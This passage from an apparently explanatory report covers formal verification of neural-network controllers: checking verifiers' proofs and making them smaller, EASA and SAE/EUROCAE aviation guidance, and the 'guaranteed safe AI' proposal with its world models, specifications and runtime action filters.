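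*Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025) describes directly verifying a mature verifier as close to infeasible. The paper's alternative is to check the verifier's proofs with a separate checker, which must be much simpler than the verifier and offer strong guarantees of its own. Marabou's built-in checker only partly meets these conditions. According to *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025), it is a C++ program that uses floating-point arithmetic, so rounding could affect the check as well as the proof. Researchers have since built a certified checker, which has itself been proved correct.

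Proofs about large networks take up a lot of memory, because branch and bound can produce millions of cases. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) notes that a verifier also has to switch off any optimisation its proof format doesn't support. The paper proposes proving the property for a smaller, simplified network and then proving that the simplification is valid, with CORA for the simplification and Marabou for the proofs. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) presents methods for removing unnecessary proof steps. Its best method made proofs 37% to 82% smaller on average and cut checking time by 30% to 88%, but the verifier took 7% to 20% longer.

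Isac, Refaeli and colleagues (*PICID*, 2025) built a verifier that writes its proofs in Alethe, a standard format for logic solvers, so that an independent checker can read them. It produced valid proofs in the vast majority of cases and ran much faster than earlier tools that produce comparable proofs. Only a handful of verifiers can produce proofs. Ladner and colleagues list mandatory proofs for "unsat" answers as a longer-term goal of the competition, so the competition's 2026 results still depend largely on trust in the tools.

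Other researchers verify parts of the verifier. *Proving Termination and Correctness of the Partitioning Engine* (Davis, Sha and colleagues, 2026) models the component of the VeRAPAk verifier that divides up the input set. It uses Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof checker, to prove that the algorithm is correct and always finishes. The proof rules out gaps between the parts of the input set in the model, but does not cover the rest of the tool. Murray proved the theory behind the new certifier in another proof system, Rocq, but the program that runs is separate, unverified Python code.

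Tobler and colleagues' certifier was soundly verified, but it still issued certificates that the deployed networks violated, because the theorem assumed real arithmetic. Users of a verified tool therefore don't need to check it for bugs, but they still need to read its assumptions.

### What aviation authorities ask for

An aircraft regulator needs more than a proof to approve a network. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published guidance for machine learning in a concept paper, whose second issue appeared in 2024. The guidance covers systems that assist people or work alongside them. EASA treats formal methods as one optional way to show that a network's behavior is stable and robust.

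Under its guidance, the applicant also has to define the conditions in which the system will operate and show that the training and test data represent them. The applicant has to measure performance on data kept apart from training, and show that the network keeps its verified properties after conversion to the aircraft's hardware and software. This last requirement addresses the rounding problem above. Other requirements cover the explanations given to the crew and the monitoring of the system in service.

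EASA also studied formal methods with Collins Aerospace in the ForMuLA project, which published its report in 2023. The project's example was a network that estimates how much longer a mechanical part will last.

The standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE began joint work in 2019 on ARP6983/ED-324, a standard for machine learning in aviation. It covers the development process, from requirements and data to the finished product. A reachable-set certificate could supply evidence for one step in such a process, provided its input set matches the declared operating conditions.

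### The proposal for guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes using the same kind of argument for far more capable systems. The scheme has a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings, a safety specification, which defines acceptable effects, and a verifier, which produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification in the world model. In the running example, the world model would be the equation x⁺ = 0.9x + u, the specification would be the interval [−1, 1], and the verifier would be the program that bounds the loop.

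Critics doubt that anyone can write the specification. Nobody has an accepted formula for "do not seriously harm people", as they do for "stay within [−1, 1]". Supporters reply that the method can start with limited tasks, such as running a power grid, for which engineers already have written limits. This reply is reasonable, but it restricts the proposal to systems whose harms people can list in advance.

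The world model raises a harder problem. Andrew Dickson argued in 2024 that proofs are about symbols, and that nobody has models of biology or human behaviour accurate enough for proofs about them to hold in the world. Supporters answer that a world model can allow for many possible outcomes rather than one, and that a monitor can switch to a safe fallback when observations contradict the model. The learned controllers in this report suggest that both measures are demanding, because a wide error bound can leave no set of states that can be proved safe, and a fallback helps only if the monitor triggers it early enough to prevent damage.

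The third objection is scale, since the controllers in the closed-loop competition are a tiny fraction of the size of a modern language model. Supporters reply that the verifier can check each proposed action instead of the network. In the running example, a filter could compute 0.9x + u before every step and replace u with −0.5x whenever the result lies outside [−1, 1]. The check takes one multiplication, one addition and two comparisons, however large the network is.

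AI can also help write the proofs. Murray developed the Rocq proofs with Claude Code and ChatGPT, then audited the definitions, the axioms and the statements of the main theorems. A proof checker can check such proofs regardless of who or what wrote them, so people can focus on whether the theorem expresses the intended property.

Filtering actions therefore largely resolves the objection about network size, but it makes the world model more important. Predicting the effect of an action on the one-variable plant takes a line of arithmetic, but when an AI system proposes a new drug or a change to a country's power grid, predicting the effect may be harder than producing the proposal.
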